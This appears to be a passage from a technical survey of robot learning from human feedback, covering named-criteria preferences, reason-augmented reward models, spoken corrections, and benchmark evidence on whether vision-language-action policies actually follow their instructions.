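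For example, when a robot handles toast, one rollout might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. It isn't clear which is better overall, so different annotators will answer differently, and the same annotator might answer differently on another day. Collecting more labels doesn't make the question clearer.

With so few rollouts, the results for single tasks are rough. The new method's lead of five rollouts in 20 on the shorts task could be chance, though its lead of eight in 20 on toast is harder to explain that way. The bowl task also favours the new method by design, because a score for overall quality doesn't let the operator ask for the orange bowl. Without that task, the new method still leads by an average of 73% to 40%.

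The simulated results are more mixed. In one task, a robot had to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in order, without dropping them. The method using named criteria scored 0.84 ± 0.09, and the one using matched overall labels scored 0.79 ± 0.06 (standard errors over three training runs). This difference is too small to show that either is better. Methods that learned only from success and failure, or from imitation, scored at most 0.17, so nearly all of the gain on this task came from using preferences rather than from naming the criteria.

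In the other simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg. The policy trained with named criteria had a throughput of 1.19, against 0.73 for the one trained with matched overall labels. Both policies almost always succeeded, so the difference was mostly speed. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. With overall labels, an annotator who wanted the right peg would have had to prefer slow rollouts to fast ones, which presumably taught the policy to favor slowness. With separate labels for peg and speed, the policy combined the two and placed the nut on the right peg faster than in any recorded placement there.

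People hope language will provide this structure, in which one part of a wish can change while the rest stays the same. Torne and colleagues also claim that only their method allows an operator to redirect the same policy to the left peg afterwards. Their results don't quite support this, because the policies trained on overall labels reached the left peg in 96% and 97% of attempts, though more slowly. Perhaps asking for a low overall score was enough to send them there.

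Named criteria make each label 1.85 times faster to collect, according to Torne and colleagues, because the annotator watches two videos once and then answers several questions about them. A pair with five criteria still takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall label.

For the toast task, 295 pairs produced 1,477 labels under 41 names. The names cover only six topics, and many are synonyms, such as "hygiene" and "cleanliness". On the shorts task, annotators first judged whether each fold had happened, then moved on to wrinkles and alignment once the robot could fold reliably. Teachers in the shape game also changed what they talked about as the learner improved.

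The annotators had less freedom than the method's name suggests. According to the paper's appendix, Torne and colleagues chose the criteria in advance for three of the four real tasks, although elsewhere they describe the criteria for the shorts task as the annotators' own. The policy also accepts only the criteria it was trained on, so someone who sees the robot scrape a plate and wants to add "no scraping" needs new labels and more training.

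### Giving a reason for the choice

A reward model can fit every preference label and still learn the wrong thing. Suppose a person always prefers the rollout in which the robot picks up the larger of two boxes, and the larger box always happens to be red. The model might give the large red box 2 points and the small blue one 0. Those 2 points could be for size, for colour, or one for each, and the labels fit all three equally well. If the colours are swapped, the model will score the large blue box 2 points above the small red one if it rewards size, 2 points below if it rewards colour, and the same if it rewards both equally.

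Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deal with this by asking for a reason along with the label, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a list of numbers $\psi$ and splits the numbers $\phi$ that represent a rollout into two parts:

$$\phi = \phi_\parallel + \phi_\perp, \qquad \phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi$$

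The first part points in the same direction as the reason, and the second part is everything else. They contribute $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$ to the reward, respectively. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to $r_\parallel$ alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice. It also penalises any difference in $r_\perp$ between the two rollouts, to prevent anything else from explaining the choice. Finally, it limits how much of the total reward can come from $r_\parallel$, because otherwise the model could ignore everything except the reason.

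In the box example, size has to account for the full 2 points and colour for none. The reward model then scores the large box higher whatever its colour.

ReCouPLe worked well in simulation. Simulated arms handled the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour in training. The test swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the correct rollout. These are the results for picking up a cube, using camera images, after training on two tasks or four:

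| Training signal | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 17% | 53% |
| Labels, plus a separate score for the reason | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe | 71% | 96% |

Guessing would get 50%, so the model trained on labels from two tasks was mostly following colour, even though its instruction specified the larger cube. The method in the middle row used the same reasons as ReCouPLe but didn't prevent other features from explaining the choice, and it did much worse. So the reward model needs both the right words and training that uses them to rule out other explanations for the choice.

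Not every label needs a reason. In a version of the test without camera images, labels alone gave 54% accuracy, reasons on every pair gave 82%, and reasons on a quarter of the pairs gave 78%. Paraphrasing the reason in 16 ways raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. ReCouPLe also improved results on a task that wasn't in its training data, but only from 55% to 66%.

The main weakness of these tests is that a program wrote all the labels and reasons. In the cube tasks, size was the only thing that mattered, but people often give one reason when they have several, and may give one that sounds sensible rather than the one that decided their choice. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy and that they haven't tested the method on a real robot.

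The ten people in the coffee example would also give ReCouPLe conflicting reasons. If one person says "A, because it's faster", ReCouPLe requires the difference in reward between the routes to come only from speed. If another says "B, because it's steadier", the difference has to come from steadiness. No reward can satisfy both. A looser version of ReCouPLe only requires the stated reason to matter more than everything else combined, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Freeform Preference Learning avoids the conflict by giving speed and care separate rewards.

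### Names from words, amounts from comparisons

Freeform Preference Learning and ReCouPLe both use words to identify a criterion and comparisons to measure it. Words and comparisons are suited to these roles, since "be careful" indicated that tilt mattered but not how much to penalize it.

Comparisons can supply that size, and can even show how it changes with the angle of tilt. Suppose people judge only how careful the robot is, and choose a tilt of 5 degrees over 10 in 60% of cases, but 10 over 20 in 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first pair differs in score by $\ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.4$ and the second by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Going from 10 to 20 degrees therefore lowers the score about seven times as much as going from 5 to 10.

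This only works if people are a little inconsistent. When all ten agree that B is more careful than A, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with an infinite gap, so the estimated gap depends on how training limits it. More comparisons between closer rollouts would solve the problem, and so would asking people how strongly they prefer one rollout. Bıyık describes an interface that asks this. He also describes a simpler way to name criteria, in which the system asks whether the person wants more or less of a particular attribute. That needs no free text, but somebody has to list the attributes first.

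None of this settles how to trade one criterion against another. *TacStyle* (2026), which adjusts the style of robot policies that use touch, handles only one scale, and its limitations section gives "wipe firmly but slowly" as an example of what it can't yet do. Freeform Preference Learning could accept one number for firmness and another for slowness, but if the robot can't achieve both, the person has to try different numbers until they find an acceptable mix. Labeling which of two such attempts is better overall would show which mix the person prefers.

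### When a plain label is better

People can often recognise quality without being able to describe it. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, a robot first learns to peel from recordings that include the forces on the knife. The researchers then refine its movements with a reward model trained on people's preferences about peel quality. Most people could pick the better of two peeled apples at a glance, but far fewer could say whether the difference came from the pressure or the angle of the blade. A made-up reason could mislead a method like ReCouPLe.

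An overall label also covers things nobody thought to name. If no annotator on the toast task writes "don't scratch the plate", the robot gets no reward for avoiding scratches, however many other named labels the annotators provide. An annotator who notices a scratch can still count it in an overall judgement.

A robot can also learn more from each preference label without any added words. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* uses the labels to adjust the part of the robot's network that processes images, so that it detects the same visual differences as the person. The adjusted network is then used to compare what the robot sees with the preferred behaviour, and this comparison gives the reward. This takes far fewer labels than learning a visual reward from scratch.

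Whether comparisons or language take less effort depends on the person. In the spoon study, slightly more people said comparisons were convenient than said language was. But *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the problem that long series of comparisons are physically and mentally exhausting for people with paralysis who use assistive robots. In its method, users instead describe what they want in ordinary language, and a language model translates the description into rules for the robot.

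An annotator who is already comparing two videos on speed and care can also label which is better overall with one more click, so there is little reason to choose between named and overall labels.

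## Turning spoken corrections into robot behaviour

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying coffee towards a laptop would rather say "further left" than stop to label pairs of videos. They also don't want to repeat the correction tomorrow, but a robot can move left when told without retaining the correction. How often people have to repeat themselves depends largely on how the robot uses what they say. A correction may change only the current movement, it may become training data that changes the policy's parameters, or the robot may save it as text or code to use later.

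### Learning to take corrections

A policy trained only on instructions has never seen a correction, so it has no reason to respond sensibly to one. Co-Reyes and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 through meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their network reads the instruction, the current state of the world, and every earlier attempt at the task together with the correction that followed it. They trained it in a loop:

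1. The policy attempts a task.
2. An expert policy, which reinforcement learning has already produced for that task, marks what it would have done at each step.
3. A program writes a correction, and the policy tries again with the correction as an extra input. The expert marks this attempt too.
4. The network trains to reproduce the expert's actions, given the corrections so far.

The instruction leaves out things the expert knows, so the network can only match the expert by learning what the corrections mean. In one test, an agent in a six-room building had to move a green triangle to a green square without knowing which rooms they were in. The task had five steps, and each correction named the first step the agent had failed, such as "enter the blue room". Two other versions gave it only a direction ("goal room is southwest") or a verdict ("you are in the wrong room"). These are the average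 shares of steps completed on new tasks:

| Corrections received | Next step | Direction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | 73% | 43% | 8% |
| 5 | 82% | 56% | 9% |

With no corrections the agent completed 7%, so the verdicts barely helped, even though they were English sentences. The five-digit lock showed the same pattern. Five corrections that each name the next step can together describe the whole route, which makes the 82% less impressive than it looks. Still, a policy given all five steps at the start completed only 73%, so receiving them one at a time may have made them easier to use.

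The skill carried over to new objects fairly well. The agent completed 75% of the steps after five corrections when tested on combinations of colour and shape it had never seen. In a second test, a simulated gripper pushed a block towards a target, with corrections like "move a little left". It moved the block 65% of the way with no corrections and 90% after five. Reinforcement learning on the true reward needed over 1,000 attempts at each new task to do about as well.

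To get that saving, Co-Reyes and colleagues first needed a near-optimal expert for each of 1,700 tasks set in a building and 750 block-pushing tasks. None of the corrections came from humans. They also tried replacing each correction with the reward the attempt had earned, which worked badly in the building but reasonably well with the blocks. They concede that scores or preference labels might be good enough for tasks like block pushing.

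A correction doesn't change the network's parameters, so it improves behaviour only while it stays in the input. An agent given only the latest correction completed 63% of the steps instead of 82%, because it tended to forget earlier corrections and undo its own progress.

### Steering the movement under way

A person can also do part of the work by hand. Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, built a system called LILAC for people who control a robot arm with a joystick, as some wheelchair users do. The joystick has two axes, but the gripper can move in three directions and rotate in three more. In LILAC, the person's latest sentence determines what the joystick does:

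$$a = B(s, \ell)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the joystick's position (two numbers) and $a$ is the gripper's movement (six numbers). The matrix $B$ converts $z$ into $a$, and a small network calculates $B$ from the state $s$ and the sentence $\ell$.

Suppose the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf". Pushing the joystick one way moves the gripper to the book, and pushing it another way carries the book to the shelf. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit", which changes $B$ so the joystick controls the tilt. Once the book is straight, they press a button to cancel the correction.

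In LILAC, the user specifies the kind of movement in words and controls the amount by hand. This neatly solves a problem with the reward functions, where "be careful" didn't specify how much weight to give caution.

Cui and colleagues needed little training data. They recorded 50 demonstrations across five tasks, plus examples of corrections that took under two hours to collect. They saved some effort by having GPT-3 judge whether each sentence depends on the objects in the scene. If it doesn't, as with "to the left", the network ignores the objects and can learn the phrase from a single example. The network does need the marker's position to follow a correction like "towards the blue marker".

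Twelve university students tried LILAC on a real robot arm, along with the same kind of shared joystick control without corrections and a policy that worked alone after an instruction. LILAC was significantly better than both at grasping objects, moving them and completing the tasks. In the drawer-opening task, for example, the policy working alone didn't reach the drawer, and people using the joystick without corrections reached it but couldn't grasp the small knob. The students preferred LILAC on six of seven survey questions.

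Some students did most of the task through corrections, moving the robot one axis at a time, which made LILAC little better than an ordinary remote control. LILAC also processes each sentence in isolation, so it can't interpret "no, the other way". Because the corrections never change the network, the next person to shelve a book has to repeat them.

### Rewriting the mistake

To make a correction last, engineers can turn it into training data. The difficulty is that imitation learning needs examples of the right action, while a correction like "you should move closer to the cup" contains no motor command. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, used a language model to fill the gap. Their system, OLAF, works as follows:

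1. A person watches a rollout, presses a stop button when it goes wrong, and types what the robot should have done.
2. GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the gripper and the objects as numbers, and a list of simple movements, such as a small step left or a small step up. It picks the movement that best fits the correction.
3. OLAF adds that movement to the actions the robot took in the last second or two before the stop, since people usually need about that long to react.
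4. The policy trains on its original demonstrations and on the rewritten rollouts.

The policy learns to map camera images to better actions, without taking the correction itself as input. This should keep a correction such as "move left" from making the robot go left everywhere.

In simulation, Liu and colleagues started with 50 demonstrations per task and added 100 rollouts. The corrections came from a computer science student with no robotics experience. The table compares policies trained on the same rollouts, and the columns differ only in how the faulty actions were handled:

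| Task | Left as they were | Rewritten without the correction | Rewritten from a short correction | Rewritten from a detailed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can | 73.6% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Threading | 53.3% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Put a nut on a rod | 41.0% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 59.0% |
| Coffee machine | 16.0% | 45.3% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 63.8% |

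More than half of the 17.8-point gain came from GPT-4 choosing a better action without reading the correction. It was given the task and the position of everything in the scene, so it could often work out what the robot should have done. Short corrections like "move closer to the cup" added two points, and detailed ones that gave a direction added eight. Corrections helped most when they contained information GPT-4 hadn't already worked out from the coordinates.

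GPT-4 also did better on the nut task when it chose a movement from the list (59% success) than when it had to write out the whole action as numbers (49%).

Liu and colleagues report that OLAF achieved an average gain of 20.0% across simulation and a real arm. The gain is measured against a policy that imitated its own mistakes, not against the policy before anyone corrected it. On the real arm, training also used physical corrections, in which a person took over the controls. Success there rose from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another, with 34 trials each and a single training run.

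In simulation, an established method that learns only from a person taking over the controls averaged 87.4%, compared with 63.8% for words alone. Adding OLAF's rewritten actions to the takeover method raised its average to 88.3%, so words added very little for someone with the equipment and skill to steer the robot. Part of the gap between takeovers and words alone arose because the words-only data ended when the person pressed stop, so it contained no examples of how to recover. The person steering was also a PhD student with robotics experience, while OLAF is meant for people who can't steer the robot themselves.

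### Retraining the layer that gives commands

OLAF has to translate each correction into motor commands because its policy can't process language. A layered design avoids that step. A high-level policy chooses a short command based on the scene, and a low-level policy turns the command into movement. A person can correct the robot by replacing the command, and the replacement is already in the form needed to train the high-level policy.

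*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot that learns from spoken corrections. Every four seconds, its high-level policy picks a command from the training data for the low-level policy to follow. If the robot is about to miss a sponge, a person can say "stop" and then "move to the left", and the low-level policy follows that correction instead of the high-level policy's command. The system saves the correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption. The high-level policy is later trained on these examples, while the low-level policy stays frozen.

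The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials, and the gains are in percentage points:

| | Pack a bag | Make trail mix | Clean a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of people steering the robot | 1,170 | 317 | 265 |
| Different commands in those recordings | 1,054 | 104 | 33 |
| Spoken correction segments | 2,028 | 292 | 348 |
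| Success at the last stage before corrections | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Gain while a person was correcting | 25–50 | 30–45 | 15–25 |
| Gain after retraining, with nobody helping | 20–45 | 15–20 | 15–25 |

Each range covers the stages of a task, such as packing the first, second and third item. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues summarise the results as improvements "from 15% to 45%". The detailed results show that these are the smallest and largest gains, not a rise from one figure to the other.

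After retraining, the robot kept most of the improvement it had shown when a person corrected it live. It began to give itself corrections, such as opening the gripper wider before trying again, which is a good result for feedback that takes a few seconds to give. But even with live corrections, the robot was far from perfect, because the low-level policy couldn't always carry out the command, and more corrections to the high-level policy would not fix that. The tests used the same three tasks that people had corrected, so they don't show whether the robot would apply "open the gripper wider" to an unfamiliar object.

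*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses lower-level commands. At each step, a single large model first predicts a short phrase for the next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then predicts the exact action from that phrase, the task and the camera image. A person can overwrite the phrase while the robot is moving. The same phrase produces different actions in different scenes, so "move arm left" can bring a packet over a bowl in one task and fit a lid onto a jar in another.

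On eight difficult tasks, with ten trials each, RT-H succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for RT-2, which goes straight from instruction to action. When a person corrected its phrases, RT-H succeeded nearly every time. Belkhale and colleagues then compared two ways of making corrections last. For each task, they collected 30 successful episodes in which people corrected RT-H's phrases, and 30 in which people steered RT-2 with virtual-reality controls. Training RT-2 on the steering episodes lowered its success from 25% to 13%. Training RT-H on the phrase corrections raised its success to roughly 63%.

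In the RT-H experiments, corrections in words taught the robot more than steering did, whereas in the OLAF experiments steering taught it much more. The algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because Belkhale and colleagues trained RT-2 with intervention weighted regression, which averaged 86.5% in the OLAF simulations. Another likely reason is that when a person overwrites a phrase in RT-H, the model still produces the movement, so the new data look much like the old. A person steering by hand moves the robot differently, and Belkhale and colleagues suspect that 30 such episodes per task, in a single round, were enough to disturb the model without teaching it a new skill. The OLAF policies, by contrast, were small, learned one task each, and had 100 new rollouts to learn it from.

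Words seem to be a better choice than steering when the robot can already make the right movement but picks it at the wrong time. When it can't make the movement, somebody has to demonstrate it. Neither experiment shows that words are better or worse in general. The RT-H comparison also matched the number of episodes but not the time people spent on them, and it tested the corrections on the tasks where people had given them. Performance got worse on one of those tasks, where the robot often grasped a packet of oatmeal and then kept repeating "close gripper", perhaps because that phrase was slightly too common among the corrections.

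More recent designs put a vision-language model in the top layer, as in *Hi Robot* (2025), where the model issues commands to a policy trained to follow them. Such a model can draw on general knowledge about kitchens and interpret requests that nobody anticipated, but it may not track what the robot is doing. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4V as the top layer, it told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table, and to put a sponge it hadn't yet picked up in the bag. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

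*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) focuses instead on the policy that receives the commands. It shows that language can improve a pretrained policy on specific tasks, but its method doesn't take corrections while the robot is working, as Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*.

### Saving corrections as text and code

ARCHITECT, a system built by Chen and colleagues, stores corrections without training anything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a program for each task from ready-made parts, such as an object detector, a grasp generator and a motion planner. When the program fails, a person says what went wrong. The model reads this alongside a log of what the program did, rewrites the program, and saves the lesson as a "skill", a short note with some code. It reads all the saved skills before writing its next program. DROC (2023)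 and MEMO also store corrections for reuse.

For example, one person told the robot to keep lowering a box of pasta until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while it was still high enough to fall. In the resulting skill, the robot moves down by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it senses a force of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper. The model also wrote that this applies to any surface whose exact height is uncertain. Like a reward function written as code, the skill is easy to read and adjust. If the robot presses too hard, someone can lower the force threshold.

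Six people tested whether the skills carry over to a new task. They first corrected the robot as it placed a cup upright on a table, and then had it place a pasta box upright on a shelf. With no further corrections, the robot succeeded at the second task for four of the six people when it had the skills from the first, and for none when it didn't. When people could correct it during the second task, the skills cut the average number of corrections from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial, and three people didn't need to give any.

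This is the best evidence among these systems that a correction can help with a different task, but the two tasks were very similar, and Chen and colleagues chose them because they tend to fail in the same ways. The number of corrections also seemed to matter. All three people who had given at least two corrections on the first task succeeded on the second without further help, compared with one of the three who had given only one. If the robot happens to grasp the cup well on its first try, nobody corrects the grasp, so the library has no grasp correction to use when the next grasp fails.

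In a larger test, an expert gave up to five corrections on each of eight tasks, and the final programs succeeded in 81% of trials on average. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, the average was 38%. A person could see, for instance, that the gripper was letting go too far above a surface, which was hard for the model to judge from images. The VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 36% on the same tasks, but nobody had corrected it, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of a few expert corrections and good tools than for programs being better than VLAs.

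### Who teaches the robot what "left" means

A spoken correction takes little effort only because someone has already connected similar phrases to movements. For the bag-packing robot, this required 1,170 recordings of 40 to 100 seconds each, or 13 to 33 hours of steering, not counting the time to reset the scene. The operators said each command aloud before carrying it out, and a speech recogniser turned the recordings into labels. This is much faster than labelling the videos afterwards, but the robot still needed all that data to learn one task with three objects.

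Belkhale and colleagues generated the labels automatically. Their program tracks how the gripper, arm and base move at each moment, filters out small movements, and describes the rest in order of size, as in "move arm forward and close gripper". This produced over 2,500 phrases from 100,000 demonstrations. It was also more reliable than human labelling, because people often misjudged the direction of a movement from the camera angle.

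But a program like this can only label what it can measure. It could be extended to cover "slowly", since the recording includes speed, but "grasp the handle" would require a person or an object tracker to identify the handle. More detailed phrases are also harder for the robot to predict, though the right one gives it more guidance. RT-H's phrases cover only direction, rotation and the gripper, so a person can't use them to ask the robot to carry the coffee gently.

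OLAF and ARCHITECT use a language model that can already interpret words like "left", so they don't need recordings that pair phrases with movements. OLAF does need a prompt written for each task and the numerical position of every relevant object, which came from the simulator or, on the real arm, from a separate vision system. ARCHITECT needs tools that can already find, grasp and move things, and most of its failures came from the grasp generator. An ordinary VLA has neither these tools nor training on corrections, and may not respond to "tilt it back a little" at all.

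New demonstrations are also needed whenever people want to say something new. While developing the bag-packing robot, Shi and colleagues watched for moments when an operator wanted to tell it to adjust its gripper. The operators then demonstrated that adjustment, narrated it, and added it to the training data, so that a sentence would be enough next time.

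## Whether trained robot policies act on the words

The bag-packing robot acts on "move to the left" because its operators recorded that command alongside the matching movement. Most VLAs learn only from recordings of whole tasks with one instruction each, and can often succeed by looking at the scene and doing what people usually did there.

### Why a policy can do without the instruction

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain this shortcut with Bayes' rule:

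$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v) \times \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

Here $v$ is the camera image, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a$ is the action. The term $p(a \mid v)$ is a prediction, from the image alone, of what people do in this scene, and the other two terms adjust that prediction to fit the instruction. If every recording that shows a cabinet carries the instruction "open the cabinet", the image determines the instruction, so the other two terms equal 1 and only $p(a \mid v)$ is left. A policy that ignores the instruction then fits these recordings as well as one that uses it.

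How much a policy can learn from the words also has an upper limit:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the image is known. It can't exceed the right side, which is how uncertain the instruction still is given the image. If 99 out of 100 recordings of a scene have one instruction and the last has another, this limit is 0.08 bits, and a policy can learn almost nothing from the words. With four equally common instructions, the limit is 2 bits.

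Lian and colleagues trained a model with every instruction hidden. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions, so these tasks barely required language. The second model could have ignored its instructions and done almost as well, but this result doesn't prove that it did.

Other researchers have taken the instruction away from finished models, mostly on LIBERO, a popular benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks. In three of its four suites (Spatial, Object and Long), the scene usually gives the task away. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction tells them apart. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports what happened when a generic command such as "do something"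 replaced it, using a version of the $\pi_0$ model with an adjustment meant to steady its response to language. Jiang and colleagues substituted unrelated sentences, and Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated the instructions into nine other languages. The first row of the table is the model that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions:

| Policy | What it got instead of the instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
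|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without language | Nothing | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Nothing | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| $\pi_0$, adjusted | "Do something" | 79.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% | 69.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | An unrelated sentence | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | A Spanish translation | 63.8% | 97.8% | 11.2% | 83.4% |

With proper English instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ score above 90% on every suite. Without them, policies still do well wherever the scene alone shows which task to do, but on the Goal suite they do about as well as if they picked one of the ten tasks at random. The Goal results suggest that OpenVLA-OFT's 97.8% with Spanish instructions on another suite comes from inferring the task from the scene rather than from understanding Spanish.

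The shortcut works better for some models and settings than for others. Without an instruction, the ordinary $\pi_0$ averaged only 18.5% success. It may depend more on the words, or an empty instruction may disrupt it because the input is unfamiliar. Lian and colleagues also tested their two kinds of model in SIMPLER, a simulator that looks different from the real scenes used in training. The model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary model of the same design reached 55.2%. They attribute this gap to the shortcut failing in unfamiliar surroundings, but it also suggests that the ordinary model learned something useful from the words.

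### Robust to rewording, or not reading

A robot should do the same thing when an instruction is reworded, so benchmarks give higher scores to policies that still succeed after the rewording. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 79.5% of the time on the language changes in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025). Newer systems do better. One that *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates reached 83.9%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 91.2%.

These scores are hard to interpret, because rewording an instruction has no effect on a policy that ignores it. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot the instruction "xxx" instead of asking it to put the salad dressing in a basket, and the arm followed nearly the same path to the dressing. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty space where the bottle normally stood. *RoboSeed* cautions that its result doesn't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

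The Goal suite is again more informative. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on reworded Object tasks but 53.2% on reworded Goal tasks. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrases in another benchmark, LIBERO-Para, can also substantially lower success on the Goal suite. Policies that do need the instruction therefore often depend on its exact wording.

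One would expect this if the policy uses the instruction as a label for a task it has memorised. Jiang and colleagues found more evidence for this when they replaced the object names in the instructions with random nouns. On the Goal suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed the original task 81.5% of the time, down from 98.0%. The remaining words were usually enough to pick out the right label, whereas someone who understood the sentence would have been confused by a request for objects that weren't there.

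Unlike a label, an instruction can be split into parts and recombined, and the hope was that those parts would map onto parts of the task. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on when asked to do either, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for one and then the other.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

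A weakness of testing with nonsense or deleted instructions is that they have no correct response. Asking for a different object that the robot could easily reach avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues ran this test on real arms, and the robot mostly went for the usual object. In simulation, they also tested two world-action models, which learn to predict upcoming video frames as well as actions. These did no better, completing the task with the requested object in at most 1.3% of trials.

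Fang and colleagues built a larger version called LIBERO-CF, with 50 new requests in familiar scenes. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether it completed the requested task, and whether it did the old task instead:

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
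| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of these failures could be due to a lack of skill, since the policies had not practised the new tasks. To check, Fang and colleagues took 15 of the requests and removed the object that the policy had learned to handle in each scene. The instructions stayed the same, but average success rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the requested object 64.4% of the time instead of 39.0%. The policies therefore had more skill than they had shown, and could often find the right object from its name once the usual one was gone. They understand at least some words, but the familiar task usually influences them more than the instruction does.

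### Corrections compared with trying again

These tests all concern task instructions. Manner instructions matter at least as much for supervision, because when a robot has just failed, a person mostly wants to tell it how to do the task differently. Park and colleagues tested whether VLAs can use this kind of advice, which they call How-level, on four simple tasks in SIMPLER, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

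The researchers first ran each model and collected its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro then received a video of each failure, with a log of the gripper's height and distance from the object, and wrote a correction in one or two sentences. One correction was to move the gripper further right, in line with the spoon's handle, before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand. All were possible to carry out, and 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

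Each failed episode then ran again from the same starting position in three ways:

1. A retry kept the original instruction and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random noise in the policy's actions.
2. A correction kept the old seed and added the advice to the instruction.
3. An inverted correction kept the old seed and added the opposite advice, such as "left" where the correction had said "right".

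If a policy used the advice, it should succeed more often with a correction than on a retry without advice, and least often with an inverted correction, which gives the opposite advice. Three general-purpose VLAs had 390 failures between them. Retries succeeded in 110 of these episodes (28.2%), corrections in 50 (12.8%) and inverted corrections in 46 (11.8%).

The comparison has an obvious flaw. Only the retry had a new seed, and a new seed might help by itself because the old one had already led to a failure. Park and colleagues therefore reran the corrections with the new seed too. They also tried a neutral sentence with the old seed, which just asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. The results below pool 684 failures from the three general models and two others designed to follow instructions better:

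| Added to the instruction | Old seed | New seed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 20.9% |
| Neutral sentence | 19.7% | – |
| Correction | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Inverted correction | 8.2% | 10.5% |

The seed explains almost none of the difference between corrections and plain retries. With the same new seed, corrections still rescued about half as many episodes as a plain retry, and did no better than corrections with the opposite meaning. The neutral sentence did nearly as well as a retry, so extra text wasn't the problem in itself. Something about the words for movement and grippers made these policies perform worse, whether the correction was the original or its opposite.

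Corrections fell short of retries even when the mistake began at the first step, as it did in nearly half of the failures. In those cases, the shortfall can't be due to giving advice at the start that applies only halfway through.

Park and colleagues then tried giving advice during the run. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checked the scene every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, average success for the three general VLAs changed from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it gave a new instruction at every check, their success fell to 56.5%, and success for the two models designed to follow instructions fell from 62.8% to 45.8%. Some of the advice was probably wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the reruns, but the test is realistic because a robot in use would also get imperfect advice.

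### Training on one instruction per movement

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In a recording, the robot reaches, grasps and then carries, but the instruction stays the same throughout, so the model has no examples of different words paired with different movements within a task. They divided 43,771 real robot recordings from a public dataset into segments and had GPT-5.4-mini write a sentence about the movement in each segment, which produced 272,662 new instructions. They left the recorded actions unchanged. They then trained the five VLAs with this enriched text, and trained control models the same way with only the original instructions.

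To see whether movements followed the words, they compared the path under each correction with the path under its opposite. If the advice was "left", the gripper should end up further left than it did under "right". They counted only left, right, up and down. These are the averages across the five models:

| | Controls | Trained on segment instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Movement followed the stated direction | 52.7% | 84.4% |
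| Median difference in that direction | 0.15 cm | 1.74 cm |
| Failures rescued by a retry | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Failures rescued by a correction | 5.9% | 12.1% |
| Failures rescued by an inverted correction | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Success with no advice | 50.9% | 52.8% |
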